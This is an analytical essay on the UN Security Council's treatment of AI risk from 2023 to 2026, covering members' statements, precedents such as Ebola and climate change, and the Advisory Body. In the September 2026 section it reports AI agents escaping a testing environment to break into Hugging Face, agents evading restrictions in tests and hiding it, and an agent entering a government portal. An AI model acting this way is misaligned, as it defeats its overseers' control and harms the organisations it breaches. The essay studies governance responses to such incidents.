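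Council members mostly described familiar dangers that AI would make worse: cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorism and new kinds of weapon. They could therefore add AI to their existing concerns without accepting anything Zeng had said. France's ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, worried "above all" about cheap mass propaganda, and pointed to disinformation campaigns in Mali, in the Central African Republic and around Russia's war in Ukraine. Gabon's delegate said that AI could pose "a genuine threat" to peace if governments failed to regulate and control it. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, mentioned unintended consequences as well as misuse.

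The United States also attributed the danger to AI's users. Its delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said that AI could "compound threats and intensify conflicts" by spreading falsehoods, amplifying bias and inequality, strengthening malicious cyber operations and worsening human rights abuses. He said no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He promoted an American political declaration under which military AI would be accountable to a human chain of command, and described voluntary guidelines for companies. He did not mention the extinction statement, which the heads of several American AI laboratories had signed seven weeks earlier.

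The United States was one of the few members to raise the possibility of Council action. It welcomed further talks in the Council on "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misuse AI to undermine peace. Such talks could in principle lead to sanctions. But like most Council business, they would concern something a state or group had already done, not the risk that a company's next model might escape control.

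The United Arab Emirates spoke of threat and urgency without mentioning catastrophe. Omran Sharaf, its assistant minister for advanced science and technology, saw only a "brief window of opportunity" to agree on rules. The press release of the UAE Mission to the UN (2023) opened with his call to assess the threat that AI posed to international peace and security. He also warned against overregulation, saying that researchers in emerging economies needed flexibility. Japan's state minister, Takei Shunsuke, summed up his approach as "instead of worrying, deal with it".

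Members mostly used what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based language. In *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a commentary written that week for the Millennium Project, a futures research group, Glenn (2023) complained that no country distinguished existing narrow systems from artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, though Zeng had mentioned superintelligence. That omission made it easier to leave out extinction, because the signatories mostly feared systems that nobody had built yet.

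### Russia's rejection of the link

Russia was the only member to deny a general connection between AI and threats to peace. Its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called attempts to establish one "somewhat artificial" in the UN's translation. The English text that his mission published, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, has "somewhat far-fetched", so the pun on "artificial" came from the UN's interpreters or editors.

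He complained that the British concept note gave no concrete arguments for the link, only a set of unrelated technological trends that could apply to any area. The criticism was partly fair. Woodward had claimed only that the Council had a role in considering how new technologies "intersect with its mandate", and her note moved quickly from biosecurity to deepfakes to the protection of software. But it also covered armed conflict and peacekeeping, which are plainly the Council's business.

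Polyanskiy then supported his case with an answer from a chatbot, which he had asked whether AI threatened international peace and security. The answer began by saying that AI "can pose certain threats" to both, and listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that AI agreed with him, but the answer, if it counts as evidence, supported the British position.

Polyanskiy's better argument was that experts should first establish what the risks were and how large, because there were far more unknowns than knowns. He expected this to take years, according to the UN record, or "more than one year", according to his mission's text. Sharaf argued instead that because AI was fast-moving and uncertain, states should not wait for a crisis before acting. Polyanskiy's approach would avoid rules against imaginary dangers, but it offers little protection if a danger becomes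 clear only when it is too late to stop, which is what the developers feared.

Polyanskiy, speaking for Russia, said that the main source of danger was the "unscrupulous champions of AI" in Western democracies. He accused American intelligence services of interfering in technology companies, and Meta of permitting calls to kill Russians. He also gave figures on inequality, including that 89 per cent of Europeans had internet access, compared with 25 per cent of people in low-income countries. He wanted states to lead in regulating AI under their own laws, and opposed "supranational oversight bodies" and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on others. So Russia would have rejected an international inspectorate even if the Council had agreed that AI was dangerous.

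### Brazil's warning against securitizing AI

França Danese opened with a paragraph on the promise and perils of AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He did this to show how far the technology had come, and noted that the text contained conceptual errors. He implied that other innovations relevant to security had often begun in the military. AI, he said, had developed mostly as a civilian technology, and its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He therefore thought it premature to see AI "primarily through a lens of international peace and security".

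He said that armies would certainly use AI and that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents. But members should take care "not to overly securitize the topic by concentrating discussions in this Chamber". Because AI touched every part of life, he said, the discussion had to stay open to a wide range of views. He considered the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion, and pointed to an existing working group on digital security that was open to all UN members.

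The diplomat França Danese had thus applied the Copenhagen School's term, securitization, to AI on the first day that the Council formally discussed it. He used it in a slightly different sense, because the school's concept starts from what a speaker claims, whereas his worry was about the forum. He feared that if AI became chiefly the Council's business, governments would come to see it chiefly as a security problem, whatever anyone said about extinction. Both ideas concern what happens when an issue leaves ordinary politics.

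The word "overly" suggests that he accepted some securitization, and his stern warning about weapons of mass destruction confirms it. He was content for the Council to treat military AI as a danger but objected to treating all AI that way. The UN's press summary reported mainly his remarks on human control of weapons. It left out his preference for the Assembly and his objection, which was the only explicit argument against securitization in the debate.

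Ghana's representative made a similar point. He said that making principles for AI should "not be the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake in how the technology developed, and that AI would be hard to restrain without global consensus. Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, saw a larger role for the Council. She said it had a responsibility to monitor AI and the threat it might pose to peace, but should take its guidance on the legal framework from the General Assembly.

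The objections were more about the Council's powers over AI than its right to discuss the subject. Only Russia disputed that right, and its representative, Polyanskiy, still took part. Frazier wanted the Council to play an "anticipatory role" and push for strong governance of AI, but by sharing experience. Most members who proposed a task for the Council wanted it to watch, study or respond to misuse while other bodies wrote the rules.

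*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports Arias's finding that permanent members were more likely to frame climate change as a security issue, since they gain influence when a subject moves to the Council, while small island states were less likely to, since they may lose control of the agenda. Responses to AI fit this pattern only in part. Brazil and Ghana, both elected members, preferred wider forums, but Russia objected most strongly despite having a veto.

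### Silence on the agency proposal

None of the fifteen members endorsed the agency that Guterres had recommended at the start of the meeting, although he had credited the idea to member states. None mentioned the IAEA. Several encouraged him in general terms. Zhang said that many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study. Ghana supported his efforts on the New Agenda for Peace, and Ecuador welcomed his recommendations for that agenda, which covered national strategies, military AI, counter-terrorism and autonomous weapons.

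China came closest to the idea of an agency when Zhang recalled a policy paper in which Beijing offered to promote "an international mechanism for universal participation" in governing AI security. He did not say whether this mechanism would be an agency or something else, such as a regular conference. Gabon asked for control mechanisms guaranteed by the UN but also left their form open. Mozambique's treaty would have needed some means of monitoring AI, but only after the evidence had come in. Only Russia answered the proposal clearly, rejecting supranational oversight.

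No one took up Zeng's more modest suggestion of a Council working group either. Zhang came closest to a reply when he remarked that the Council "could conduct in-depth studies" of AI in conflict. Britain, which had convened the meeting, pointed members to its own summit, and the United States pointed them to its own declaration. Glenn judged that every member except Russia seemed to favour a global framework provided by the UN. That describes China, France, Gabon and Brazil fairly well, but it overstates the positions of the United States and Britain, whose delegates spoke of the UN as one forum among several.

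Diplomats usually arrive with speeches that their capitals have approved, so they may not have had time to answer a proposal made an hour earlier. This explanation is more plausible for the working group than for the agency, which Guterres had discussed publicly five weeks before. Some delegates also responded to what they had just heard. Baeriswyl quoted Zeng's demand that AI "should never, ever pretend to be human" and cited Clark on the need for a common framework, but she left out what Zeng said about extinction in the same speech.

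### How much a first briefing can prove

Judging by their fifteen statements, Council members partly accepted the warnings. They largely agreed that AI was a security matter, but they did not adopt extinction as the reason to act, and those who discussed rule-making mostly wanted it to happen outside the Council. This may be an unfair test, because nobody had asked them to decide anything. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) stated that "no outcome is anticipated". James Kariuki, the British deputy ambassador, had told PassBlue that his government wanted "a serious discussion" of the opportunities and risks.

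The reply is right about formal support. The Council meets Côté's definition of an audience, but it had no measures before it, so the lack of a decision does not show whether members would have authorized any. Governments new to a subject also tend to be slow to commit themselves. Brazil's ambassador asked for humility because even the best researchers could not yet measure the problem. A delegate who did not mention extinction may have had no instructions on it.

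This explanation is less convincing for moral support, which needs no vote. Any ambassador could have said, without legal consequences, that their government shared the scientists' fear for humanity, and eleven were willing to link AI to threats against peace. Russia, Brazil and Ghana also addressed whether the Council was the right forum, a question that was not in the concept note. Security Council Report had predicted the day before that some members would do so. The format allowed members to endorse the warning, but only two endorsed anything close to it.

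Press coverage of the meeting had much the same emphasis. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, a republished Reuters story, led with China's fear of a "runaway horse" and the American warning against repression, and ended with Russia's doubts that the Council was the right forum. It mentioned that Zeng, a scientist, had briefed the Council in July but not what he had said about extinction, although the extinction warning had made headlines when Guterres relayed it in June.

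When the Council held a high-level debate in September 2025, members still disagreed over whether to centralize AI governance or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

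## What the Council has decided on AI, compared with AIDS, Ebola and climate change

By the start of December 2026 the Security Council had held four formal meetings devoted to AI and several more in which AI was a main theme. It had not adopted a resolution on AI or found that AI threatened the peace. The lack of a decision in July 2023 proved little, because nobody had asked the members to decide anything. That they still had not acted after three more years of meetings is better evidence of the Council's position, especially when compared with how it treated AIDS, Ebola and climate change, three earlier non-military dangers.

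### From a determination to a meeting without a result

An Article 39 determination is a formal finding by the Council, normally in the text of a resolution, that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The Council judges case by case and need not show that an attack has occurred. The finding allows but does not oblige the Council to use its powers under Chapter VII, which Article 39 opens. When the Council means to use them, it usually writes that it is "acting under Chapter VII".

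Most resolutions on general themes contain no such finding. The Council uses them to encourage governments, instruct peacekeeping missions or ask the Secretary-General for reports. It can also describe a danger that falls short of a threat to the peace as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully. It did so for the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, as Security Council Report noted in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

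Presidential statements rank below resolutions, but they can be harder to obtain because any of the fifteen members can hold one up, whereas a resolution can pass over the objections of several elected members. A press statement also needs everyone's agreement, but the president releases it to the media and it does not count as a Council decision. Many meetings end with none of these and produce only a verbatim record. Arria-formula meetings and informal interactive dialogues have no verbatim record.

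### AIDS, Ebola and climate change

The United States used its presidency of the Council in January 2000 to hold a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the Council's first on a health problem. In July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, stressing that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This conditional wording fell well short of an Article 39 determination. The resolution's requests mostly concerned peacekeepers, who were to receive training in preventing infection and voluntary testing and counselling. The Council had accepted that a disease could be a security problem, but it acted only on peacekeeping, which it already managed.

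The Council went further on Ebola. On 18 September 2014, when about 2,600 people had died in West Africa, it unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. About 130 governments co-sponsored the resolution. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had already asked the UN for help, and the Council had peacekeepers in Liberia, so it was not acting against the wishes of the affected countries.

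Even then the Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, and it ordered no sanctions. Resolution 2177 declared the outbreak a threat, but it also called on states to lift the travel and border restrictions they had imposed in response. The resolution clearly succeeded on the looser test of securitization, which requires only that the audience accept the threat. Floyd's stricter test considers exceptional measures, which in this case came mainly from national governments, and the Council tried to restrain some of them.

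Climate change is the closest match to AI. Britain used its Council presidency to convene the first debate on climate change in April 2007, and did the same for AI sixteen years later. More than fifty delegations spoke in the 2007 debate. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, a large group of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. China doubted that the Council had the expertise. The debate produced no agreed text.

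Four years later, under a German presidency, the members agreed on a presidential statement that the possible effects of climate change might, in the long run, "aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. In 2023 most members described AI the same way, as something that worsens other dangers. Ireland and Niger put a general resolution on climate and security to a vote in December 2021. Twelve members supported it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

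The three cases suggest that the Council agrees more easily when a danger is already killing people, the countries worst affected want the Council involved, and no permanent member is the source. All of this was true of Ebola. Climate change was slower, and any serious remedy would have affected the economies of the permanent members. Extinction from AI resembles climate change more than Ebola on all these points, and in some ways it is a harder case. In 2007 the Council could draw on decades of climate science, whereas in 2023 researchers disagreed on whether the AI danger was real.

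The objection to the Council was weaker for AI in another respect. Opponents of the 2007 debate could point out that governments were already negotiating under a climate treaty that almost every country had joined. No comparable forum existed for AI in 2023. The General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue only in August 2025.

### Who wants a subject in the Council

Governments may also have institutional reasons for calling something a security problem. Arias's study of UN climate speeches suggests this, because permanent members of the Council were more likely than small island states to use the language of security, although rising seas threaten the islands most.

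The finding describes tendencies, and individual speeches can be exceptions. In the 2007 debate, Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, compared the danger they faced to the danger from guns and bombs. Speeches also show how governments choose to present a subject, which may differ from what they believe about it.

Permanent members called three of the four formal meetings devoted to AI (Britain in 2023, the United States in 2024 and France in 2026), which seems to fit Arias's result. But within a year the United States went from convening a meeting to resisting international rules, while keeping its seat and its veto. A change of president explains that shift better than the Council's structure does. Elected members, especially South Korea, Greece and Latvia, also did much of the work.

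### Every product since July 2023

The Council's meetings on AI are part of a longer series on technology. Security Council Report counted 23 thematic meetings on technology from late 2016 to the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them in the Arria format. The table lists those most relevant to AI after the first meeting, along with the events of 2026.

| Date | Format and convener | Subject | Agreed result |
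|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Arria-formula; Albania and the United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Formal; Switzerland | Scientific developments and peace | Presidential statement |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal; United States | AI | None |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula; Greece, France and South Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI | None |
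| 24 September 2025 | Formal open debate; South Korea | AI | None |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict | None |
| 23 September 2026 | Formal; France | Risks from the most advanced AI | None |
| 29 October 2026 | Formal open debate; Greece | Emerging technologies and shipping | None reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Formal open debate; Latvia | Technology and conflict resolution | None reported |

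The presidential statement of October 2024 is the highest-ranking product in the table. According to Security Council Report, it shows that all the permanent members agreed that scientific and technological developments deserved more systematic attention, as far as they affect peace and security. They included Russia, which had questioned the link between AI and the Council's mandate in 2023. But the statement concerned science and technology in general, so supporting it did not require a government to say that AI was dangerous, let alone that it might destroy humanity.

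In its formal output, the Council has gone less far on AI than on climate change, which had its own presidential statement after four years, and much less far than on AIDS. It has made no finding on AI like the one it made on Ebola. The Council has also voted on climate change, but reports of its work show no draft resolution on the general risks of AI, so no permanent member has yet had to veto one in public.

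### How the choice of speakers changed the danger

The member that convenes a meeting proposes the experts who brief it, and the main danger discussed changed with the speakers. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the December 2024 meeting. The two outside speakers were Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. LeCun favoured open models and worked for Meta, which let others download and adapt its models. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Li argued for public investment and policy based on evidence. In the expert briefings, only LeCun mentioned extinction, and he dismissed it.

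Nine months later, South Korea reversed the emphasis. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate that Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as the main event of the country's Council presidency. Yoshua Bengio, one of the first names on the extinction statement, told members by video link that, if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He added that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions and never harm people, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

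Bengio divided the danger into concentrated power, malicious use and loss of control. He said loss of control could put "humanity as a whole at risk" if AI systems operated irreversibly beyond anyone's control. He said members should plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". This was closer to the extinction statement than Guterres's 2023 paraphrase had been, because Bengio based his case on the size of the possible loss and did not claim it was very likely. He wanted countries to agree on red lines and develop technical means of checking that others kept to them, as they had for nuclear weapons.

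The other expert at that meeting, Yejin Choi of Stanford, feared that most of the world would be left out of AI. A handful of companies in a few countries built the leading models, which worked less well in many languages other than English. She asked governments to pay for smaller systems, public computing and training for researchers. Developing countries had a similar fear of being left behind, which the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, identified as a recurring theme of the debate.

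Lee combined the two concerns. He borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, which might grow into a predator "that devours us" or into a companion, and warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries with and without the technology. According to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, he also recalled that the nuclear threat had been the UN's central concern at its founding. According to the United Nations summary, David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, told the Council that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics. He thought the only way forward was "resilience", which means living with a danger rather than preventing it.

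The United States and Russia still objected. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. According to Security Council Report, Russia again asked how so broad a theme related to the Council's mandate. South Korea had obtained a much fuller account of the developers' warning than the Council had heard in 2023, but it still had no agreed text.

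### A statement by four members and a closed dialogue

Some members took a smaller step on 31 December 2025, when Slovenia, on the last day of its two-year Council term, issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center described it as a careful text that avoided taking a position on how to govern AI.

The four governments recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". "Remain seized" is the Council's own phrase for keeping a matter under consideration, and usually closes its resolutions. Here only four of the fifteen members used it, and they could commit only themselves. They also insisted on compliance with international law and asked governments and others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". They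 said AI makes cyberattacks and false information easier. Pytlak attributed the statement's caution to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI, and thought the statement left room for later work. It shows weak support, because France was the only permanent member to join.

The informal interactive dialogue of 2 September 2026 avoided the dispute by focusing on AI's benefits. It covered practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center considers this a less contested place to start, since permanent members that are developing military AI will resist limits on it. Resolution 1308, which dealt with AIDS among peacekeepers, is a precedent for starting with what the Council already manages. But early-warning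 tools for mediators have less to do with the extinction warning than peacekeepers' health had to do with AIDS.

### The developers in the chamber, September 2026

Three weeks later, on 23 September, the Council discussed the warning itself at a meeting chaired by Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister of France, which held the presidency that month. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) called it the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents made by OpenAI had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

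France argued that AI was the Council's business because it gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can be used for harm. This argument connected AI to weapons, which the Council handles routinely, and did not depend on anyone accepting that AI could escape control.

Bengio first said that AI agents had recently behaved in unacceptably dangerous ways and had done things that would be crimes if people had done them, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. Some had evaded restrictions in tests and tried to hide it. He said the companies admitted that their products might carry catastrophic risks but had offered no convincing technical solution. "This council faces an unprecedented threat," he told the members, and he called the dangers "real and imminent", The Korea Times reported. A year earlier he had asked them to prepare for something that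 might be improbable. Since the speaker was the same, the choice of briefers cannot explain the whole change in the warning, and the July attack had happened between the two briefings.

Bengio also proposed licensing the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing would go further than the working group Yi Zeng suggested in 2023, because a regulator could refuse permission. It need not be an exceptional measure, since medicines are also licensed.

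Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who appeared by video, said in his own voice that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks and considered them grave enough for the Council. He then offered it modest work, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) shows:

- "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons;
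- methods of evaluating AI that keep pace with its development;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

He also wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Of the proposals, the ban on biological weapons is closest to the Council's existing powers. In resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council used Chapter VII to require every state to adopt laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Members could in principle extend that approach to AI without deciding whether AI might end humanity. The other proposals would need technical bodies that the Council does not have.

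Sam Altman of OpenAI was less direct. He said people building AI had made statements so dystopian that they resembled the plots of bad science fiction. He acknowledged that more capable systems could concentrate power or make decisions that people no longer understood or controlled. "This moment calls for extreme care," he said. He wanted publicly accountable governments to shape the most important decisions, and competing countries to cooperate. Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the reports of his speech do not show him repeating it.

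Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with his fellow briefers about the nature of the danger, though his company was the victim of the attack. He said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry" of power, in which attackers outmatched defenders and a handful of companies or countries outmatched everybody else, and he therefore saw open models as important tools. He also objected to "fear-based narratives" and to describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction. "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. His company's business depends on open models, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so each executive recommended conditions in which his own firm could prosper. That does not make any of them wrong, but the Council had no experts of its own to judge between them.

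### The answers of the permanent members

The members' replies were more explicit than in 2023. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the rapid advance of AI was no reason to halt its development or restrict it through new global structures, according to *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

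China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. In 2023 his predecessor wanted humankind to be able to press a pause button. The Russian technology site CNews reported that Fu also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. China thus supported common rules more than the United States did, while presenting American dominance as part of the problem those rules should solve.

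Barrot said AI's capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He urged states to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. He said Britain would make AI central to its presidency of the G20 group of large economies the following year. Russia agreed that keeping AI under human control came first, but said each state should decide on its own controls.

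All four speakers thought that rapid progress created risks requiring government attention, and France and Britain wanted governments to act on them. But the meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the speed of development, RMF24 reported. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed to reporters on the margins of the General Assembly that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a government portal containing health statistics. Reports of the Council meeting mention no request that the Council investigate either incident.

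The United States and China did reach a narrow agreement that week on handling AI incidents, but they made it outside the Council. It dealt with a practical problem, and neither government had to endorse Bengio's or Amodei's description of the danger.

### From September to December

Nothing adopted in the following weeks changed the Council's position on AI. Global Issues reported that the members had been due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September, their first in five years, after tense negotiations over wording on new technology. The wording was difficult even though the Council has worked on digital technology longer in terrorism than in any other field.

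On 29 October Greece held a debate on emerging technologies and maritime security. According to El Balad's preview, Greece warned in its concept note that cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyber tools could let groups with little conventional military strength disrupt shipping, food supplies and trade. Members could recognise this threat from recent attacks on ships. El Balad expected Russia to resist a broad role for the Council on AI, and China to oppose extending the Council's role to particular maritime disputes.

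By then Greece and Latvia, with eight other members, had announced an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Security Council Report had recommended a group with the same name in March. Germany and several other members had set up a similar group on climate and security in 2020, so this step again follows the climate precedent. An informal group does not need every member's consent, and it can bring in specialists and draft wording for resolutions, but it cannot decide anything for the Council.

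Latvia, one of the members most interested in AI, scheduled the group's first meeting for November, when it held the Council presidency for the first time. Before Latvia's debate on 24 November, its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, said that AI's effect on peace would stay on the Council's agenda. She added that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Reports of the debate mention no agreed outcome.

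The General Assembly also struggled to agree on AI. On 25 November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. Russia proposed the text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, according to CNews, which reports slightly fewer abstentions. The draft supports wider access to AI for developing countries, opposes monopolies held by a few companies or states, and expressly excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

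The vote weakens one explanation for the Council's inaction, that governments agree on AI but want to deal with it elsewhere. Russia had long said that AI belonged outside the Council. When Russia took the subject to the Assembly, governments divided again, this time mainly over access to the technology and control of it.

### Why there has been no decision

Security Council Report and the Center on International Cooperation both looked for reasons in the Council's procedures and politics. On procedure, Security Council Report points out that the Council has no standing agenda item on AI and receives no regular reports on it. AI comes up when the member holding the presidency chooses it, and the next president may have other interests. The table above supports this, since nearly every entry has a different convener.

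New York University's researchers stress that AI differs from the cases governments designed the Council to handle. The Council responds best when its members can identify an actor and attribute its conduct to a state. AI involves private companies, systems whose workings outsiders cannot easily observe, and attacks of uncertain origin. The researchers also find that members have not worked out when AI might amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. They note that the Council lacks regular access to technical experts and has no systematic way to draw on the UN's new scientific bodies.

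The lack of work on Article 39 shows in governments' letters about cyberattacks. Security Council Report examined letters complaining of serious incidents and found that few cited the article. After Georgia reported a large cyberattack in 2020, Council members discussed it behind closed doors but agreed on nothing. Estonia, Britain and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, which Russia denied. If an AI agent carried out an attack that nobody had instructed, there might be no state to accuse even if everyone agreed on the facts.

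Procedure and legal uncertainty do not fully explain the Council's record on AI. Nine votes are enough to place a subject on the agenda, and the Council declared Ebola a threat to international peace and security even though a virus, like AI, is not an identifiable actor. The New York University researchers themselves conclude that the Council mostly has the machinery but lacks "the political will to retool it". In practice, a new agenda item or committee would need more agreement than the permanent members now have. Security Council Report also identifies divisions among the permanent members as the main constraint.

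American opposition matters most. The United States has a veto, many of the leading companies are American, and its government has told the Council it will not let dialogue become governance. Sponsors of a strong text would expect it to fail. On climate change, Ireland and Niger accepted that risk and forced Russia to veto their draft publicly. France could have done the same over AI in September 2026, but there is no report that it circulated a draft.

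### Debates as a way of building norms

The New York University researchers argue that judging the Council by the number of its decisions undervalues it. Its debates establish AI as a matter of peace and security, give governments a place to state their positions, and spread ideas such as "meaningful human control" over weapons. When governments repeat those ideas in the Council and the General Assembly, they may contribute to customary international law, which forms from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Repetition also makes an opposing position harder to defend and may supply wording for a later treaty.

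The history of climate change offers some support. The Council's first debate on the subject, in 2007, produced no text, but ten years later the Council recognised the effects of climate change on stability in a resolution on the Lake Chad region of Africa. Members had begun to apply the theme to a particular conflict rather than only argue about it. Attention to AI has also grown quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate of 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier.

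But speeches alone can't establish the principle as customary law. The states that build and use military AI would also have to act on it, and the researchers expect the permanent members among them to resist regulation. Each time the United States rejects global governance or Russia insists on national control, other governments have evidence that no common rule exists.

The ideas that governments have repeated most also concern human control over weapons, which Guterres was demanding before the developers issued their warning. Loss of control over general-purpose AI became a main topic of a Council meeting only in September 2026, when France and Britain asked for safeguards against it and the United States refused to accept the danger as a reason for international limits.

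## The High-Level Advisory Body and what it recommended

Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, as he had promised at the June press conference. The extinction statement may have sped up the appointments, but the idea was older. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, notes that he had included the idea in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation.

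At the launch Guterres described the "surreal experience" of watching an app make him deliver a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak, according to the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. IISD reported that he asked the members to address the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and the opportunities it offered. He also wanted early advice on how AI could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The terms of reference told the members to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which was in tension with the permission to draw up plans for an international agency.

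### The thirty-nine members

Guterres chose the members from government nominations and a public call. The United Nations counts over 2,000 nominations, while draft slides for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. He appointed 39 people from 33 countries, who served for a year in a personal capacity. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google and its parent company Alphabet.

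Five members came from technology companies, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). Besides Manyika, they were Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, Mira Murati of OpenAI and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. At least seven members worked for governments. Most of the others were academics or worked for non-profit groups, and one was a Franciscan. Each permanent member of the Security Council had at least one national on the body.

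At least one member, Yi Zeng, had signed the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed. The group therefore included informed advocates of the warning, though they were a small minority.

In *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the UN's press office called the body the world's "first and most representative expert group" on AI. Western countries supplied only about a third of the members, which partly supports the claim. But the UN listed members by nationality, so Manyika appears under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Crampton under New Zealand, although all three were executives of American companies. No government or public had elected any of the members.

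Manyika's position is the easiest to criticise, because he was a co-chair from one of the industry's largest companies and the members wrote that nobody could justify the concentration of decisions in the AI industry. But the five company members could not outvote the other 34, and the members also wrote that governments could not leave AI "to the whims of markets alone". Company influence would more plausibly show in what the members left out, such as any binding duty on developers. That omission may have another explanation, since the members reported that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization.

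### Sorting risks by who is harmed

The members published an interim report in December 2023, two months after their appointment. Their final report summarises its five principles: governments should govern AI inclusively, in the public interest, together with the governance of data, through a universal network of many kinds of participants, and in line with the UN Charter and human rights law. In the interim report, the members also ranked seven tasks for international institutions by how much authority each would need, from watching for new developments and building scientific consensus at the bottom to making norms and holding states to them at the top.

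In the consultations that followed, the principle on human rights and the Charter won the most support. Some respondents asked for an institution with "muscle and teeth". The members concluded from the feedback that states would need to agree on treaty obligations before any institution could monitor or enforce them, and that nobody had yet made the case for such an institution.

Both reports classified risks by who might suffer. The members thought a complete list of AI's dangers would be "a fool's errand" and wanted policymakers to ask who was at risk, where, and who should answer for it. The final version has four headings:

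- For individuals, it includes manipulation, surveillance, lost jobs and contact between AI and chemical, biological or nuclear systems.
- Under politics and society, it includes discrimination, damaged elections, autonomous weapons and the escalation of conflicts.
- The economic risks range from concentrated power to dependence on foreign technology, and even include using too little AI.
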